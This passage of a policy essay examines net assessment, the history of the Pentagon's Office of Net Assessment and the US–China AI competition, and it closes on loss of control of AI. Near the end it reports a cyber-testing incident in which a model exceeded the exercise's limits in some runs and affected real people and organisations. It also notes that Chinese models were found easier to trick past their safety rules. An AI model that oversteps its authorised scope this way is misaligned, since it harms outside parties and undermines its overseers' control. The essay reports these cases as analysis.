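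Net assessors get worse feedback than weather forecasters, who can check 20 daily forecasts in less than three weeks. Suppose an assessor makes one yes-or-no judgment a year about the position ten years ahead. The first result arrives in year eleven and the twentieth in year thirty. Even then, someone who answered by tossing a coin would have about a one in seventeen chance of getting at least 14 of the 20 right.

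Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century hospital doctor who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He made his predictions by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands, so he was giving them the disease. Similarly, if an assessor warns that a rival is preparing for war and his own government arms, the rival may arm in response, which seems to confirm the warning. If the rival backs down instead, the assessor can say the warning worked.

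Over some twenty years, Philip Tetlock, another psychologist, collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that on average they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. His results count against net assessors only when a diagnosis contains a forecast, as important diagnoses usually do.

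### Checking the work in parts

A defender of the method can reply that any outsider with the same files can check the data and try other measures now, rather than wait thirty years. Later analysts did much the same with the models of a war in Central Europe.

Reasoning is harder to check, but a secretary could give the same file to two teams and have them work separately. If one team concludes that Arden can hold its island and the other that it can't, the answer depends on which team the secretary asks. The secretary could conclude less from agreement, especially if both teams had learned the work from the same teacher, as most of the Office's staff did.

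A reviewer could also list and date the neglected questions an assessor raised, then check when the rest of the government took them up. Marshall would get some credit for questioning the estimate of Soviet military spending before the CIA announced its revision. The reviewer would also have to list the questions Marshall missed, such as terrorism before 2001.

An assessor who fails these checks does not deserve much trust, but passing them is not enough, because none of them tests how the assessor weighs everything together. Kahneman and Klein described professionals who are skilled at some parts of a job and not at others. An auditor may be very good with accounts and much less good at spotting signs of fraud, without knowing the limits of their skill. Similarly, an assessor who has often been right about ships may feel equally sure about a war at sea.

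This also helps to judge Admiral Moorer's 1973 objection that civilians should not assess military matters. It is a good argument for having officers check an assessment, but a weak one for letting only officers write it. Officers do get prompt feedback on some things. A general who has moved a division by rail knows how long it takes, and would notice if a civilian allowed half that time. But no officer has had repeated practice at judging a rivalry over twenty years, so an admiral has no better claim than an economist to expertise on the overall balance. An admiral also has an interest in the answer, since his service's budget may depend on it. The Navy's own 1974 assessment contained faults that a civilian found.

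### What the research literature offers

Researchers haven't agreed on how to do net assessment well, which makes an outside reviewer's job harder. For their July 2026 review, Schäfer and colleagues followed PRISMA, a standard from medical research for recording how a literature search was done and what was rejected. They searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for English-language work published from 2010 to 2025.

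Schäfer and colleagues first ran a narrow search in Scopus, which found only 15 relevant works. They then widened it to related terms, institutions, countries, methods and great-power rivalry, and found 204 publications. Removing duplicates left 150, of which 142 met the language and date limits and went on to abstract screening. They do not say how many they finally included, though reviews that follow PRISMA are supposed to report that number.

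The search had other weaknesses. The date limit excluded Marshall's 1966 paper, Cohen's 1988 article and Bracken's guide. The reviewers also left out publications that mentioned the internet, to avoid unrelated fields, so they may have missed some work on cyber conflict.

Schäfer and colleagues write in their introduction that no consistent theoretical and methodological foundation is yet discernible, and they give this as a reason for doing the review. Their results support a milder claim, that five themes recur in the literature but researchers have consolidated its theory only to a limited degree. The stronger claim may well be true, and it fits with the absence of a manual, but their search did not establish it. If it is true, a reviewer has no agreed standard for calling a step in an assessment a mistake, as there is in medicine when a doctor skips a standard blood test.

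In place of such a standard, Schäfer and colleagues describe quality control through organised disagreement, in which red teams attack the main assumptions and staff record dissenting views. This is sensible, but they list no study showing that offices with red teams diagnose better than those without, and they call for research comparing the different designs.

They also conclude that net assessment has the most effect where the office is independent and close to the leaders. They cite an article by Rosen, who worked in the Office, and one by Robert Angevine and Jeffrey McKitrick, who edited a book that the Andrew W. Marshall Foundation co-published. These writers know the work well but are not detached from it.

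Schäfer and colleagues want a small German office attached to the chancellery or the National Security Council. They suggest measuring its success by how many major decisions follow a net assessment, how quickly the government carries out the office's recommendations, and how far Germany reduces its strategic dependencies. An office that persuaded ministers to act quickly on a wrong diagnosis would do well on the first two measures. The second is also an odd measure for a method that is supposed to leave recommendations to others.

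### How the Office's design earned trust

When people can't score an adviser's judgment, they often look at how the adviser works. Supporters of the Office of Net Assessment pointed to its independence. Marshall told the staff they were there "to inform, not to please". CNAS describes an office of about a dozen people, with about $20 million a year for research, that sent its findings straight to the Pentagon's senior leaders so that nobody in between could block or dilute them.

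Reporting directly to the secretary protected the Office's unwelcome conclusions, but it left very few people in a position to object to bad ones. Cohen, quoted in The New York Times (2025), said that some of the Office's papers went to only one or two readers. Twelve people served as secretary of defence while Marshall was director, averaging a little over three years per term. None of them could see within a single term whether a ten-year judgment had proved right, though Donald Rumsfeld returned for a second term after 24 years.

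Marshall stayed for more than forty-one years, long enough to check how every ten-year judgment he had made before 2005 turned out. This is the best argument for keeping one director so long, because a director who leaves after four years never gets that feedback. But his long tenure also made Marshall the main judge of his own work. He had trained many of the people who might have criticised it, and no successor came in to reread his files until he was 93.

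Secrecy protected intelligence sources and made it easier to be frank about American weaknesses. It also kept the assessments from historians, economists and foreign specialists who could have caught errors. These effects are hard to separate because the same page may reveal a weakness in American radar and contain the assessor's worst mistake. Some of the secrecy may have been unnecessary. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator from Iowa, accused the Office of improperly classifying taxpayer-funded work, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases (2025).

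The research money let a small staff draw on many fields and pay for unpopular ideas, but it also gave them many studies to supervise. If an average study cost $250,000, $20 million would buy 80 a year, or six or seven for each of twelve people, on top of their own writing. The money may also have reduced the number of informed critics, since some of it went to former staff such as Krepinevich and Watts. By 2013, former staff filled defence think tanks across Washington, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon Think Tank Moved in Org Chart Shuffle* (2013).

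The staff were free from daily business, so they had time to think about slow changes. But an office that studies the next twenty years can fall behind for a long time before anyone complains, whereas people would complain the same morning if the secretary's daily briefings stopped.

### Grassley's complaints

Grassley's criticism began with the Office's contracts with Stefan Halper, a professor who had also been an FBI informant in the investigation of Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In January 2019 Grassley asked the Pentagon's inspector general to examine the payments to Halper. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (2019) listed his questions, which included who had approved the contracts, what Halper was required to do and what he did. Grassley (2019) took the answers to mean that the Office's controls over paid work were "weak or non-existent".

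The Washington Times (2020) reported that the inspector general found Halper had not documented conversations with the experts he had proposed to consult. Grassley said these experts included Russian intelligence officers. Without records, nobody can tell whether a study rests on talks with Russian officers or on published articles, and a reader who thinks it rests on the talks will trust it more.

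In January 2022 the inspector general reported on a wider inquiry into 20 contracts, and Grassley read some of the findings in the Senate, according to the Congressional Record (2022). The Office's staff had inappropriately done the job of the contracting officer's representative, the official who checks that a contractor delivers what the contract requires. The staff and an office that supported them had also failed to keep complete files, including signed contracts.

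Grassley's most serious complaint was that the Office had stopped doing its main job. According to The Washington Times, he cited James Baker, who succeeded Marshall in 2015 and had testified that the Office had not done a net assessment since 2007. In April 2020 the Pentagon removed the word "shall" from a line in the Office's directive about producing net assessments. Grassley proposed cutting the Office's $20 million budget in half. Baker defended his small staff as capable and busy.

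If Grassley described Baker's testimony accurately, the gap began eight years before Baker took over, so Marshall was responsible for much of it. How bad the gap was depends on what counts as a net assessment. Grassley (2020), in *Office of Net Assessment*, told the Senate that the Office existed to produce one every year. If Desch's count of about twenty-five is right, it had never done so. The staff kept commissioning studies after 2007, and some may have been useful. But the Office apparently produced no overall judgments in those years that a critic could score.

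Grassley's interest in Halper was partly political, since Halper had informed on members of Trump's campaign. The inspector general's findings about the files don't depend on Grassley's motives. They also don't show whether the Office was right about China, Russia or anything else, because a study's paperwork can be complete or missing regardless of the quality of its analysis.

### The closure and the restoration

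Grassley (2025) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the new secretary of defence, on 7 February 2025 to complain that the Office had not fully answered his questions since 2019. On 13 March Hegseth ordered the Office closed. The news site Breaking Defense obtained his memo and described it in *Hegseth ‘disestablishing’ Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon’s strategic analysis specialists*. Civilian staff were to move to other Pentagon jobs and military staff to return to their services, and officials were to end the Office's contracts. Hegseth also gave his deputy 30 days to produce a plan for rebuilding the Office in line with the secretary's priorities.

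Grassley welcomed the order with "Praise the Lord" and said it would save taxpayers more than $20 million a year, Fox News (2025) reported. The Pentagon spoke of efficiency and pressing challenges. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, thought the motive was at least partly political, because a Pentagon social media account had accused the Office of taking part in a "Russian collusion hoax". RSIS called the closure a major win for China. That assumes the Office's recent work was good, but RSIS had no more access to the work than other outsiders, and neither side had a public score that could settle the argument.

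In October 2025 Hegseth restored the Office with a smaller budget and a lower rank. Schäfer and colleagues write that it no longer reports directly to the secretary and that the Pentagon has tied it more closely to its existing structures. Chuck Hagel had ordered a similar demotion in December 2013, when he made the Office report to the under secretary for policy, but by 2025 its staff again had a direct line to the secretary. An official between the Office and the secretary can catch mistakes that a busy secretary would miss. He can also hold back a conclusion that embarrasses his own department, which the direct line was meant to prevent.

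As of late 2026, the Office still appears to exist in this reduced form. *Department of Defense Key Officials* (Historical Office, Office of the Secretary of War, 2026) is the Pentagon's official list of senior posts, current to August. It lists no current director of net assessment and puts the post under "Former and Disestablished Positions". This does not mean that the Office closed again, since its new head may be too junior for the list.

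### Britain, Russia and China

Britain set up the Secretary of State's Office for Net Assessment and Challenge inside its Ministry of Defence in 2021. The office reports directly to the defence secretary, as Marshall's did to the American one, and studies long-term trends and Britain's place among its competitors. Its staff also question the ministry's own assumptions, which is why "Challenge" is in the name. When they regularly tell officials they are wrong, they get quick replies from people who know the details, and some of those replies will expose the office's own mistakes. But the office answers to one minister, who can ignore challenges he or she dislikes.

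Schäfer and colleagues describe the Russian and Chinese counterparts as much closer to decision-makers. In Russia, the Centre for Military-Strategic Research works under the General Staff, which plans the country's wars. Its analysts compare economies, populations, industries and leadership styles as well as military forces, and their assessments feed directly into military doctrine and planning. Schäfer and colleagues cite only one paper for this account, by Jacek Durkalec.

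Since the early 1990s, Chinese leaders have compared countries by "comprehensive national power", which covers military, economic, political, technological and cultural strength. A State Council research centre, institutes with government ties, the military academy and an intelligence bureau of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces, share the work. Schäfer and colleagues judge that these institutions, which could in principle correct one another, have hardly any independence from the leadership.

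Because Russian analysts are close to the leaders, their papers are more likely to be read, and they may know more about their own side's plans than Marshall's staff did. But they also have more reason to tell their superiors what they want to hear. Russia's expectation of a quick victory in Ukraine in 2022 shows that an established system of assessment does not prevent a very large error, but we can't tell from it whether the centre's analysts made that error or gave an unwelcome warning.

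The American office's independence has a similar limit. Marshall's staff could contradict a general without losing their jobs, but Hegseth closed the office with one memo.

### Proposals for an office to watch AI

In 2023 Senators Michael Bennet, Todd Young and Mark Warner introduced a bill for an Office of Global Competition Analysis, which would have judged how the United States compared with other countries in the most important technologies. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

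A more recent proposal builds on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Department of Commerce. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a paper for the America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) proposes that Congress make part of CAISI a "frontier analysis unit". The unit would collect voluntary, confidential reports from American AI companies, help the intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI, and report quarterly on the state of the competition. The commerce secretary had already told CAISI in June 2025 to assess international competition in AI, but had not required regular reports.

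This was only a proposal when Mahmood wrote on 31 March 2026. CAISI had 20 to 30 full-time employees, and no law authorised it. It had received $30 million in total since 2024, about what Marshall's Office used to spend on research in eighteen months. Mahmood asks for $50 million to $100 million a year.

The unit would be easier to check than Marshall's Office in two respects. Its reports would go to the president's national security adviser, cabinet secretaries and the leaders of several congressional committees, so more than one critic would see a weak argument. Only an annex would be secret. Feedback would also come much sooner. Suppose each quarterly report contained ten judgments about the next twelve months, such as whether the best Chinese model will match a named American one on a particular test. After four years, 120 of them would have come due, while an assessor who made one ten-year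 judgment a year would still have no results.

Prompt feedback meets only one of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, though. The environment must also be regular, and AI may change too fast for that. An analyst who learns in 2026 that computing power is the best guide to a country's position may find by 2028 that something else matters more.

Mahmood is more confident. He argues that a small office could have used research begun in 2019 to foresee the rise of large language models, and trends visible by 2022 to foresee the energy shortage that followed. "Straight lines on graphs could have told us the future," he writes. He may be right about those two cases, but he chose them after seeing which trends continued. As with the Office's warnings about China, a fair test would also count the misses, which in this case are the trends that looked equally steady in 2019 but have since changed or stopped.

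A bigger problem is that Mahmood also wants CAISI to help American companies win the AI race and to act as their "front door" to the government. Its analysts would be judging American companies' progress while their colleagues tried to help those companies, and would rely on the same companies to volunteer information. A company that wanted looser rules or more government support could choose to share the reports that made China look closest. If Congress creates the unit, it could reduce this risk by separating the analysts from the staff who help industry and paying outsiders with no stake in the companies to check the unit's figures.

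## What would a net assessment of the US–China AI competition say?

Anyone can attempt a rough net assessment of AI from public sources, without waiting for a new government unit. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American research group, already publishes something close to one. It gives each technology a standing, a direction and a level of confidence. SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rated both the standing between the United States and China and its direction as "Contested", with moderate confidence in both judgments.

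SCSP compares both sides, as Marshall did, and complains that American intelligence agencies are allowed to assess only China. It also gives confidence levels, which improve on Marshall's four questions because those did not cover how sure the assessor was. But its label "contested" is too broad, since it could mean a shrinking American lead, a tie, or a field in which each country leads in half. Most of the data is also from 2023 and 2024, which is old for AI.

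In 2026 SCSP replaced these labels with a scorecard. Its analysts choose metrics in five categories: innovation, industrial capacity, markets, talent and the government's use of its power to help the industry. They rate each country from 1 to 5 on every metric, note which way it is moving, and take an average for each category, weighted by the importance of each metric. They do not combine the categories into one number because that would require assuming how much each category matters.

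This restraint is sensible, but the same problem arises inside each category. In an invented example, the United States scores 5 for its best models and 2 for published research, while China scores 3 and 5. If models count three times as much as research, the United States leads by a weighted average of 4.25 to 3.5. If research counts three times as much as models, China leads by 4.5 to 2.75.

SCSP also wants the United States to win. It offered its 2025 series as a roadmap for strengthening the American position, and one of its 2026 reports is subtitled "How America Wins the AI Diffusion Race". A group that wants Washington to do more has a reason to find the contest close. In its June 2026 "strategic net assessment" of quantum technology, SCSP put the United States ahead in four of the five categories and stressed that China was closing the gap. That may well be true, but readers have reason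 to compare such judgments with those of people who have less stake in the answer.

Standing, direction and confidence are still useful headings if an assessor applies them to one measure at a time. The period covered below starts in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China.

### Chips and electricity

A laboratory with more AI chips can train larger models and serve more customers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States has acquired 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and that its share was 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. These figures are from October and appear in a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (He Yingchen 何映辰, 2026).

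China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of their total computing power, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the average elsewhere. Counting chips alone would repeat the mistake in the Navy's charts, where an aircraft carrier counted the same as a missile ship.

Epoch worked mainly from customs records, because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. These records could miss smuggled chips and chips made entirely in China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Even if the whole $3.2 billion gap was smuggling, it equals only 4 per cent of what Microsoft spent on AI in 2025. Far more chips would have to be missing from the records to overturn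 a lead of seven to one.

China's computing power can grow even as the American share of the world total rises. If that total doubled from 100 units to 200 while China's share fell from 12 to 10 per cent, China would still go from 12 units to 20.

China is also making more of its own chips. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told Congress in April 2026 that domestic chips took nearly 41 per cent of the Chinese market in 2025 (Chan 2026, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*). Before 2023, the American company Nvidia alone had at least 90 per cent. But Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which the Dutch company ASML makes. They use older machines, which waste more chips and raise the cost of each one. Chan concludes that the export controls have slowed China in the near term but may speed up its chipmaking in the long run.

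Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, is more dismissive. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says China has placed few orders for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy. He thinks the Chinese are trying to build their own chips and are "probably many years behind". The small number of orders shows that China wants to stop depending on Nvidia, but it doesn't show how far behind China is.

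The gap is clearest among the largest sites. China had three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres in July 2026, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026). *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that one Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. These large sites account for only about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, so they are better evidence of who can train one very large model than of national totals.

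China has the advantage in electricity. Chan reports that it added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and that in four years it has built as much capacity as the entire American grid has. He cites a forecast that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 49 gigawatts. About 80 per cent of China's new capacity is solar and wind, which often stand idle. But even if all the capacity added in 2025 averaged only a fifth of its maximum output, it would supply 108 gigawatts, more than twice what American data centres are forecast to use.

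Most of this power will go to Chinese homes and factories, but it can also help make up for weak chips, though not for missing ones. Huawei links hundreds of its chips into one system that performs well but uses more power than an American equivalent. In the United States, power may be the tighter limit. In the Brookings discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (Hass, Chan and Edelman, 2026), David Edelman, a former White House official, pointed to long waits for grid connections and said that far fewer data centres were on the way to completion than companies had announced.

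### Models and researchers

American companies make the best models, but estimates of their lead vary widely. Chan told Congress that Chinese models were "several months or more" behind. Edelman said the answer depends on whom you ask, and gave figures of three, six and 18 months.

The Chinese commentator Zhou Li (周力, 2026) argues in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* that the gap keeps narrowing. He points to Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth among 189 models. He chose results that favor China, and rankings in this field change quickly. Still, China, which has a tenth of the world's computing power, had produced one of the world's best models.

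A lead measured in months can also stay the same while the difference in ability grows. If an ability doubles every six months, a laboratory six months behind has half as much of it as the leader. If progress speeds up and the ability doubles every three months, a laboratory six months behind has a quarter as much as the leader.

Chinese laboratories have kept up partly through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described large campaigns of this kind. Chan thinks distillation can improve a model only so far, and that Chinese researchers have made real advances in efficiency. To the extent that distillation does explain China's progress, though, China's position depends on continued access to American models.

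China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run because the makers publish the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Edelman says that some American companies feel uneasy about Chinese models but use them anyway, at about 5 per cent of the price.

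It is less clear how much China gains from this. When Airbnb downloads Alibaba's model, Airbnb gets a cheaper service and Alibaba may earn nothing. But engineers who learn to build on Chinese models may later buy Chinese cloud services and chips, and download counts don't measure how often that happens.

The evidence on talent is poor. Chan says that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of those at a leading AI conference in 2022. That figure is four years old, and the researchers add to China's strength only if they work there. SCSP called the United States a top destination for the best researchers, but it relied on a 2023 study. A researcher who grew up in China and works in the United States could count as a Chinese strength in Chan's figure and an American strength in SCSP's assessment.

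### Use in the economy and the armed forces

American companies earn far more from AI, but China is stronger in putting it into machines. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and it can draw on suppliers that also serve makers of electric cars, phones and batteries. But Chan considers the American companies Waymo and Tesla the leaders in self-driving cars. *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms* (Zhou Zhou, August 2026) reported an American survey that was very favourable to China on AI in the physical world. The number of robots sold is weak evidence of economic benefit, since a factory may buy a robot for show. A better measure would be how much more each country's firms produce because of AI, but nobody seems to have comparable figures for the two countries.

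Military use of AI is the hardest part of the competition to judge. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* describes rapid Chinese work on autonomous drones and a system that lets the army draw on civilian AI firms. It also cites the American government's judgment, in its 2026 threat assessment, that Beijing aims to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030, but that judgment concerns China's aims rather than its strength.

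Zhou Li cites foreign press reports that American forces used generative AI to help select targets in operations against Iran. He also notes that the Pentagon has labelled Anthropic, one of the best American laboratories, a supply-chain risk. American forces may therefore have more experience with AI in war but less access to some of their country's best models. Neither point shows which country's forces would fight better with AI.

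| Measure | Standing | Direction | Main source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | US ahead, about 7 to 1 | Towards the US | Epoch AI, in He Yingchen | High on who leads, moderate on the ratio |
| Electricity | China ahead in new and spare capacity | Towards China | Chan | High on supply, low on its effect on AI |
| Best models | US ahead by 3 to 18 months | Possibly narrowing | Hass and colleagues | High on who leads, low on the months |
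| Open-weight models | China ahead in downloads | Towards China up to April 2026 | Chan | Moderate |
| Talent | Unclear | Unclear | SCSP | Low |
| Use in the economy | US ahead in revenue, China in robot production | Towards China in robots, otherwise unclear | Chan | Low |
| Military use | Unclear | Use growing on both sides | The Cipher Brief | Very low |

### What the two sides want

The United States and China also organise AI development differently. In the United States, a few private companies decide what to build, and many of their leaders want artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do almost any mental task a person can. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. Chan says the Chinese government aims instead to spread AI through manufacturing, health care, research and public services. He calls China "AI-pilled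 but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders take AI very seriously but are not betting on AGI.

Chan's reading fits China's published plans. But what a country does with few chips is a poor guide to what it would do with many, because its choices may reflect scarcity rather than preference. Chan attributes China's emphasis on efficiency and applications partly to the shortage of chips and money, and he accepts that companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about general AI.

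In November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay that complicates this picture. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet.

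The warning is one sentence in a long essay that does not call for slower development. Qing Yuan uses it to argue that no country can manage the risks alone, then criticises unnamed countries for export controls and for bypassing the United Nations. Marshall read a Soviet tank marshal's article as a defence of the tank forces' budget. A reader could similarly take this essay as part of China's case against American chip controls, though the author may also believe the warning. Two months earlier, China had dismissed similar American warnings as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026).

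The essay suggests that some people close to the Party leadership think AI could become much more than a tool for factories, but it does not show that Beijing wants to build such a system. The stronger evidence against Chan's reading comes from the laboratories. The Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea", according to jacquesthibs. "Application first" therefore seems to describe what the Chinese state pays for well, but it is a much less reliable guide to what Chinese laboratories would do with enough chips.

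### Ahead at what?

The United States has about seven times as much computing power as China, but China leads in downloads of open models. Both measures are accurate enough for their own purposes. Computing power helps predict which country will train the next record-breaking model, while downloads help predict whose models a clinic in Nairobi will build on.

People often choose the measure that suits their own side. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that American debates concentrate on chips, the best models and cloud services, which makes the US position look better than it is and hides the markets where China could do well.

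Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, goes further and denies that there is a single race. His 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, *The Myth of the AI Race*, treats the best models, computing infrastructure, influence over the world's technology, and the use of AI in physical systems such as robots and weapons as separate contests. A lead in one does not automatically bring a lead in another, so he thinks each country will most likely lead in different areas. Six months earlier, Kahl and Mitre had counted at least five races in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*.

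People who believe in a single race can accept everything in the table and still say that one row matters more than all the others. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history, traces this view among American officials to the ideas that general AI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever got it first. On this view, a general AI could do AI research and help build a better system, which would do the research even faster. A laboratory that started six months ahead might soon be the equivalent of years ahead. Its government could use that lead to outdo its rival in weapons, science and industry, and China's robots and power stations would then matter little.

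Kahl's evidence does not refute this, because it comes from a period when no laboratory had such a system. The single-race view also has gaps. A rival that copies methods, steals a model or trains on its answers can catch up without repeating all the work. The leader also needs time to turn a better model into weapons or factories, as well as chips, power and machines, some of which China has in abundance. Edelman doubts there will be a clear moment when someone reaches general AI.

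The two sides disagree about whether a country whose laboratories reached general AI a few months before the other's would gain a lasting advantage. That forecast can't be settled with the measures in the table, because they all describe the competition before either country has reached general AI. A net assessor who reported only that "the United States leads" or that "each side leads in some areas" would be taking a side without saying so, the single-race side in the first case and Kahl's in the second.

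### The diagnosis

*The United States is better placed than China to build the most capable AI. It has about seven times the computing power, its share is rising, and its best models are some months ahead. Chinese laboratories have stayed close through efficient engineering and partly by training on American models' answers. China leads in open-weight models and robot production, and it can add electricity much faster. Export controls and a lack of capital keep China short of chips, but the controls have also pushed it to make its own. Slow power connections hold back American data centres. The Chinese state puts the use of AI in the economy first, though its laboratories also want general AI and might pursue it harder with more chips. Public evidence does not show whose armed forces use AI better. The American lead would outweigh China's strengths if the best models could do important things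 that models a few months older could not. Otherwise neither country has a clear overall advantage.*

This contains no dated forecast, but it does contain conditional ones. "Better placed" means that if both countries tried as hard as they could to build the most capable system, the United States would probably get there first. Any of these observations would overturn part of the diagnosis:

- China's share of the world's computing power, measured by performance, passes 25 per cent, or a reliable new count shows that it already has.
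- Chinese factories make chips as good as Nvidia's current best in large numbers.
- Independent testers rank a Chinese model first on a broad set of tests for three months running, or find the best Chinese models two years behind.
- New American data centres get their power on schedule while Chinese ones wait for it.
- Developers outside both countries switch from Chinese open models to American ones.
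- Beijing assigns a large part of China's chips to a single attempt at general AI.
- One country's new model gives it a military or economic advantage that the other still cannot match after building an equally good model.

The thresholds are judgments, and another assessor might put the first at 20 or 30 per cent. Writing them down in advance matters more than their exact values, so that nobody can explain away an awkward result later. The last observation would also largely settle the argument between Kahl and those who believe there is a single race.

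### Dangers that both sides share

A table of who is ahead counts every Chinese weakness as an American strength, even though some of them make the United States less safe. Chan told Congress that American government testers had found Chinese models easier than American ones to trick into ignoring their safety rules. The United States would be safer if Chinese models were harder to trick, because a criminal who gets help from one can attack an American hospital. He could also split the job between American and Chinese models, so that no single company sees enough to stop him.

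The United States and China are rivals in AI but also face shared dangers from it, and their dealings in 2026 reflected both. In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 15 November, the US Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026) announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. The rule requires data centres that use advanced American chips to have a licence to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

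At that meeting, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said the same day that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day he said he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails". The disputes over chips remained unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

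Bessent gave the most specific account of the agreement, which was that a human should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. In the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Xinhua's account does not mention the military agreement, and Bessent did not describe any way to check whether either side was keeping to it. The talks are therefore good evidence that both governments see some common danger, though they provide little evidence that the governments have done much about it.

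Net assessment can account for such dangers. Marshall's first question was whether the United States has a problem, and a problem can come from an accident as well as from a rival's success. But an assessor who starts by listing Red's and Blue's advantages is likely to overlook anything that would hurt both. A simple precaution is to ask, for each measure, whether the United States would be better or worse off if China improved. The United States would probably be worse off if China's military had a better supply of chips, and probably better off if China had better safeguards against misuse. It would almost certainly be better off if China became better at keeping control of very capable AI systems, since a system that escaped control in one country could do harm in both.

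## Can the method diagnose the risk of losing control of AI?

An online essay from 2023 brought net assessment to people who work on AI safety. It suggested that the method could help with long technological rivalries that might threaten humanity's survival, and it set out seven principles. Under these principles, analysts should look for asymmetries between the rivals, ask how likely scenarios would turn out instead of comparing totals, and put long-term diagnosis before short-term advice. They should also look for important questions that nobody has considered clearly, collect standardised data over long periods, and think hard about simple models. Finally, they should ask whether the rivals could avoid, limit or reshape their competition.

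Most of this repeats Marshall and Bracken, but the seventh principle is a useful corrective to Skypek's assumption that states compete by nature.

The essay also proposed asking what incentives teams at AI organisations have, how these organisations make decisions, what they see as their competitive advantages, and which groups inside them have the most influence. Marshall and Loftus asked similar questions about the Soviet military.

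All of these questions are about people, however. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their intentions, and it is not obvious who the rival is in that case. A rival state has a budget, a doctrine and habits that change slowly. An AI model may have no plan against anyone and still do harm while carrying out a task somebody gave it, and its successor a few months later may behave quite differently. An assessor therefore first has to decide what to compare.

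### Attackers and defenders

Computer security looks most like the military case because attackers and defenders keep adjusting to each other. Defenders have to guard every way into a system, since an attacker needs only one, but they know the system and can repair it. Break-ins are also common, so an assessor gets much more feedback than someone who studies wars between great powers.

AI helps both attackers and defenders, because a model that finds a software flaw can help a criminal use it or a programmer fix it. Suppose a new model finds 100 flaws in a popular program, and the programmers repair 95 of them within a month. If half the users have not installed the repairs, all 100 flaws are still open on their computers. An assessor who counted only flaws and repairs could wrongly conclude that the defenders were well ahead.

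In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute had left internet access on, as it usually did at the time, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. In Bracken's comparison with profit, this result is a gross figure, because it leaves out the effect of the safeguards. The rate would be lower for a model with working safeguards, but nobody can say how much lower without running the same exercise with them on.

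Companies can also be wrong about whether their safeguards are on. An outside commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a filter against chemical and biological misuse.

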